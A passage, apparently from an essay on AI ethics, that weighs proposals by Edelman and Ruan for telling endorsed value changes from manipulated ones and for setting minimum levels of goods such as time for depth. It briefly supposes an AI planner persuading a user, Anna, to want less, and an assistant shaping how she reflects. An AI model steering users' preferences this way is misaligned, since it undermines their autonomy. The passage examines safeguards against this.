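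Edelman and colleagues want the system to distinguish changes that a person would endorse on reflection from those produced by pressure or manipulation. This distinction fits most people's view of the tutor and the planner, but it is harder to apply to someone who talks to the same assistant every day for years, because the assistant may also influence how she reflects. Its developers could ask her to think the change over with friends who don't use it, or to spend a month without it before she decides.

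Ruan proposes judging systems by whether they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, and setting minimum levels for some goods so that no gain elsewhere can make up for a shortfall. A minimum of four hours for depth would protect that time in Anna's week even after the planner had persuaded her to want less. The minimum would also apply if Anna had never wanted depth, and the people who set it would then have to justify it to her.
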